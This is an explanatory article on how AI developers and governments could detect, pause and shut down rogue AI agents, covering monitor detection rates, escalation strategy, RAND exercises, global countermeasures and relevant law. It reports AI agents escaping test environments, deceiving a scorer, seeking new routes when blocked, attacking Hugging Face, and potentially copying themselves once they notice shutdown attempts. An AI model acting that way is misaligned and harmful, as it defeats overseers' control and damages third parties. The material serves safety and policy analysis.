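OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff had needed a reason to stop the test, and the new rule is meant to make shutdown depend less on somebody's hunch. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and OpenAI allows them to end the experiment at once.

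Until OpenAI finishes its automatic stop for evaluations, the rule still relies on somebody answering the page. Axios reports that the company eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems. OpenAI is also developing a way to halt all runs that share a task, agent type or workload type at once, which could save a lot of time in an incident with hundreds of agents.

Anthropic already has an automatic stop for its evaluations, which it introduced after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). A classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious, watches for attempts to leave the test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and notifies staff. An agent in a closed test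 has no legitimate reason to reach the internet, so the trigger is almost as clear as the price that sets off a market halt. It is much harder to write a trigger for an agent doing ordinary work inside a company, which may use the internet and other people's files all day.

Monitors that have to judge an agent's intentions miss a lot. Axios describes an earlier test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. On average, it therefore caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks per trial.

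If every trial had an independent 50% chance of detecting an attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would have got past all ten. Running the same monitor repeatedly would therefore do little about the 20 attacks it never caught. Anthropic designed the attacks to be difficult, so they probably don't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

### What a false alarm costs

Monitors also stop harmless work, and a company has to decide how likely an alarm must be to justify a pause. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of pausing a harmless run. Pausing is worthwhile if

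p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + H).

Suppose a pause destroys $20,000 worth of work, while a real incident would do $2 million of harm. The company should pause if an alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being real, so it should pause for every alarm even if 95% of them are false. If it can resume paused runs, so that a pause costs only $500, a 1 in 4,000 chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify pausing.

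A company might still carry on, because outsiders may bear most of the harm. If a firm like Hugging Face bears $1.8 million of the $2 million loss and the developer counts only its own $200,000, the developer will pause only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 9%. It would then ignore an alarm with a 5% chance of being real, even though pausing would save money overall. This is a good argument for making developers pay for the damage their agents do to others.

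Taken literally, OpenAI's rule sets a very low threshold. It is weaker in letting the agent keep running while staff check the alarm. If OpenAI could resume its runs without losing work, it could pause the agent at once and spend the half hour deciding whether to let it continue. The agent would then have 30 minutes less to do harm, without any extra checking by staff.

### Accidents and adversaries

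Gruetzemacher, who proposes a step-by-step framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, recommends automatic stops for accidents and escalating measures for adversaries. In an accident, a system malfunctions but doesn't resist correction, as happened with Knight Capital's trading software. An adversary may get around a preset limit, so defenders need further measures ready.

In the Saturday case, the engineer might begin by revoking the colleague's password. If the agent used another one, she could cut its network connection and then shut down the machines. Starting with mild measures limits the damage to unrelated work, but each one that fails shows the agent that somebody is trying to stop it and gives it time to copy itself elsewhere. If an agent can spread, starting with the measure that cuts off the most routes at once may be safer.

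Defenders may also be unable to tell an accident from an adversary at first. The agents in the July case had no plan to harm Hugging Face, but they tried to deceive a scorer and looked for new routes when OpenAI closed old ones. An automatic pause is a sensible first response in either case, provided defenders don't assume it has worked. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly advises developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures.

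### An exercise with a simulated security council

Once agents have left their developer's machines, a government may have to respond without knowing whose agents they are. RAND, an American policy research organisation, explored this problem through role-playing exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to recommend a response to the president. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts filled the rest.

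The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world, but nobody knew who was responsible. After the participants discussed what to do, the scenario jumped forward a week. They learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

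In the first half, the participants' advice depended above all on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| Rogue AI agents | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

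A wrong guess about who was behind an attack might be disastrous, because the United States could not mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. If officials blamed China for an attack by rogue agents, they would antagonise a government whose help they needed while the agents went on spreading. Participants in every session therefore wanted a faster way to identify the source. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible and so, like a trading halt, could begin before anyone understood the cause. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

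The participants wanted to switch off the systems most at risk but did not know which ones those were or whether the government could switch them off. Companies own most of these systems, and many of the robots may come from abroad. Some participants suggested building physical switches into such machines, since the agents might have compromised any software switch. Others asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one session, participants pointed out that the agents might have taken over the communications network that officials would use to coordinate the response.

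The participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The participants also wanted to understand the agents' motives and find a way to communicate with them. Such profiling would be very difficult, because the profiler would have no transcript and would not know which model to question.

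Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis, because the researchers wrote a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere. The participants also had no preparation and only two hours, whereas real officials would have staff and days to work. Nobody tested whether the measures the participants asked for would work.

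The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack. People with government experience could not name the systems they would need to shut down or say who could do it. The government can fill such gaps before a crisis. The researchers told the participants the correct source after a week. In a real crisis, identifying the source might take longer, and the first answer might be wrong.

### Three ways to stop an agent everywhere

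*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examined what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer considered three measures that the country could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global effect, and found that none was likely to work reliably and all carried serious risks.

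The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and ruin the small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field tenfold, which would leave 50 volts across the same antenna. Large computing centres are the main target, but their construction may shield them especially well, so the pulse might not disable them.

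It would also take a lot of weapons. One explosion produces more than three quarters of the full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. Far fewer would be enough if the AI ran only in a few known data centres.

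Even a successful pulse might hurt people more than the AI. It could destroy the power grid and the communications that people would need to keep fighting, while the AI might recover from backups or shielded machines. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer therefore considers this option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

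The second option is to shut down the internet, either by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses or by physically disconnecting important equipment. This would make it harder for an AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner, so some of it would probably keep working. A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and food suppliers, which depend on the internet, and it would not stop copies that already have what they need on their own machines.

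The third option is a specialised AI that would hunt down the rogue one. In principle it is the most precise of the three, because it could leave other systems alone. But it remains speculative, and nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated rogue AI. It could also do unintended damage or escape control itself.

Vermeer's conclusion does not rule out stopping an AI that has spread, because he deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to particular data centres. He thinks these are probably critical parts of any overall strategy. He also assumed an extremely capable AI that could keep running without people to maintain its machines. Agents that still needed rented computers and a supply of electricity would be easier to stop by cutting off those resources.

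Local measures would have to be very thorough, though. Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies that can double every day, and defenders shut down 99% of them. The remaining ten would become 1,280 within a week. To make the shutdown last, the defenders would have to find those ten or stop them from obtaining more computers.

### Chips that need a licence

One proposal would stop agents from obtaining more computers by controlling the chips that run them. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid operating licence. Axios describes this as a way to cut off the computing resources a rogue system needs. Defenders could stop each machine by withholding its next licence, without having to break into it.

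The length of the licence would determine how fast this worked. If each licence lasted 30 days and the expiry dates were spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 15 days of the decision and the rest within 30. With one-day licences, they would all stop within a day. But a fault at the licensing office lasting more than a day would also stop the chips that hospitals, banks and laboratories relied on.

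The authorities would also have to know which chips the agent was using. Otherwise they would have to withhold licences from everyone, which would do some of the same harm as an internet shutdown. The proposal does not help with chips people already own that lack the mechanism. Axios reports that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build in the mechanism. Existing versions of the technology would need stronger protection against tampering, and an agent that could break into a well-defended company might attack the licensing system first.

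A licensing scheme would therefore work best if governments set it up years before they need it. It could limit how far an agent spreads, but it would not delete the weights, so the agent could start again if somebody found it an unlicensed chip.

### Who may order a stop?

Somebody must have the authority to use any of these measures. Inside a company, the owner of the computers can grant that authority in advance. Public authorities have fewer powers over a running agent, and existing laws mostly cover design and reporting.

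Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state". In the Saturday case, a safe halt would mean cancelling the agent's four o'clock script as well as ending its run.

However, the duty applies to particular uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and an agent that speeds up software tests would not normally count. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it may not cover tests like OpenAI's.

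California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents it covers involve death or injury, but developers must also report, even if no one is hurt, when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

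Whether the July case qualifies is debatable, since the agents mainly acted to deceive a scorer. A report would have come too late anyway to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted less than five days from the first recovered action to the last. Such reports could still help officials and other companies prepare for the next case, but SB 53 does not empower the office to order a developer to stop an agent.

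The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The power would be most useful if a developer knew that its agents were dangerous and refused to halt them, perhaps to keep its lead over competitors. It would have made little difference to the attack on Hugging Face. For a week after the attack ended, nobody had connected it with OpenAI, so the Secretary would not have known which company to order to stop. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, and OpenAI blocked the test that day without being ordered to.
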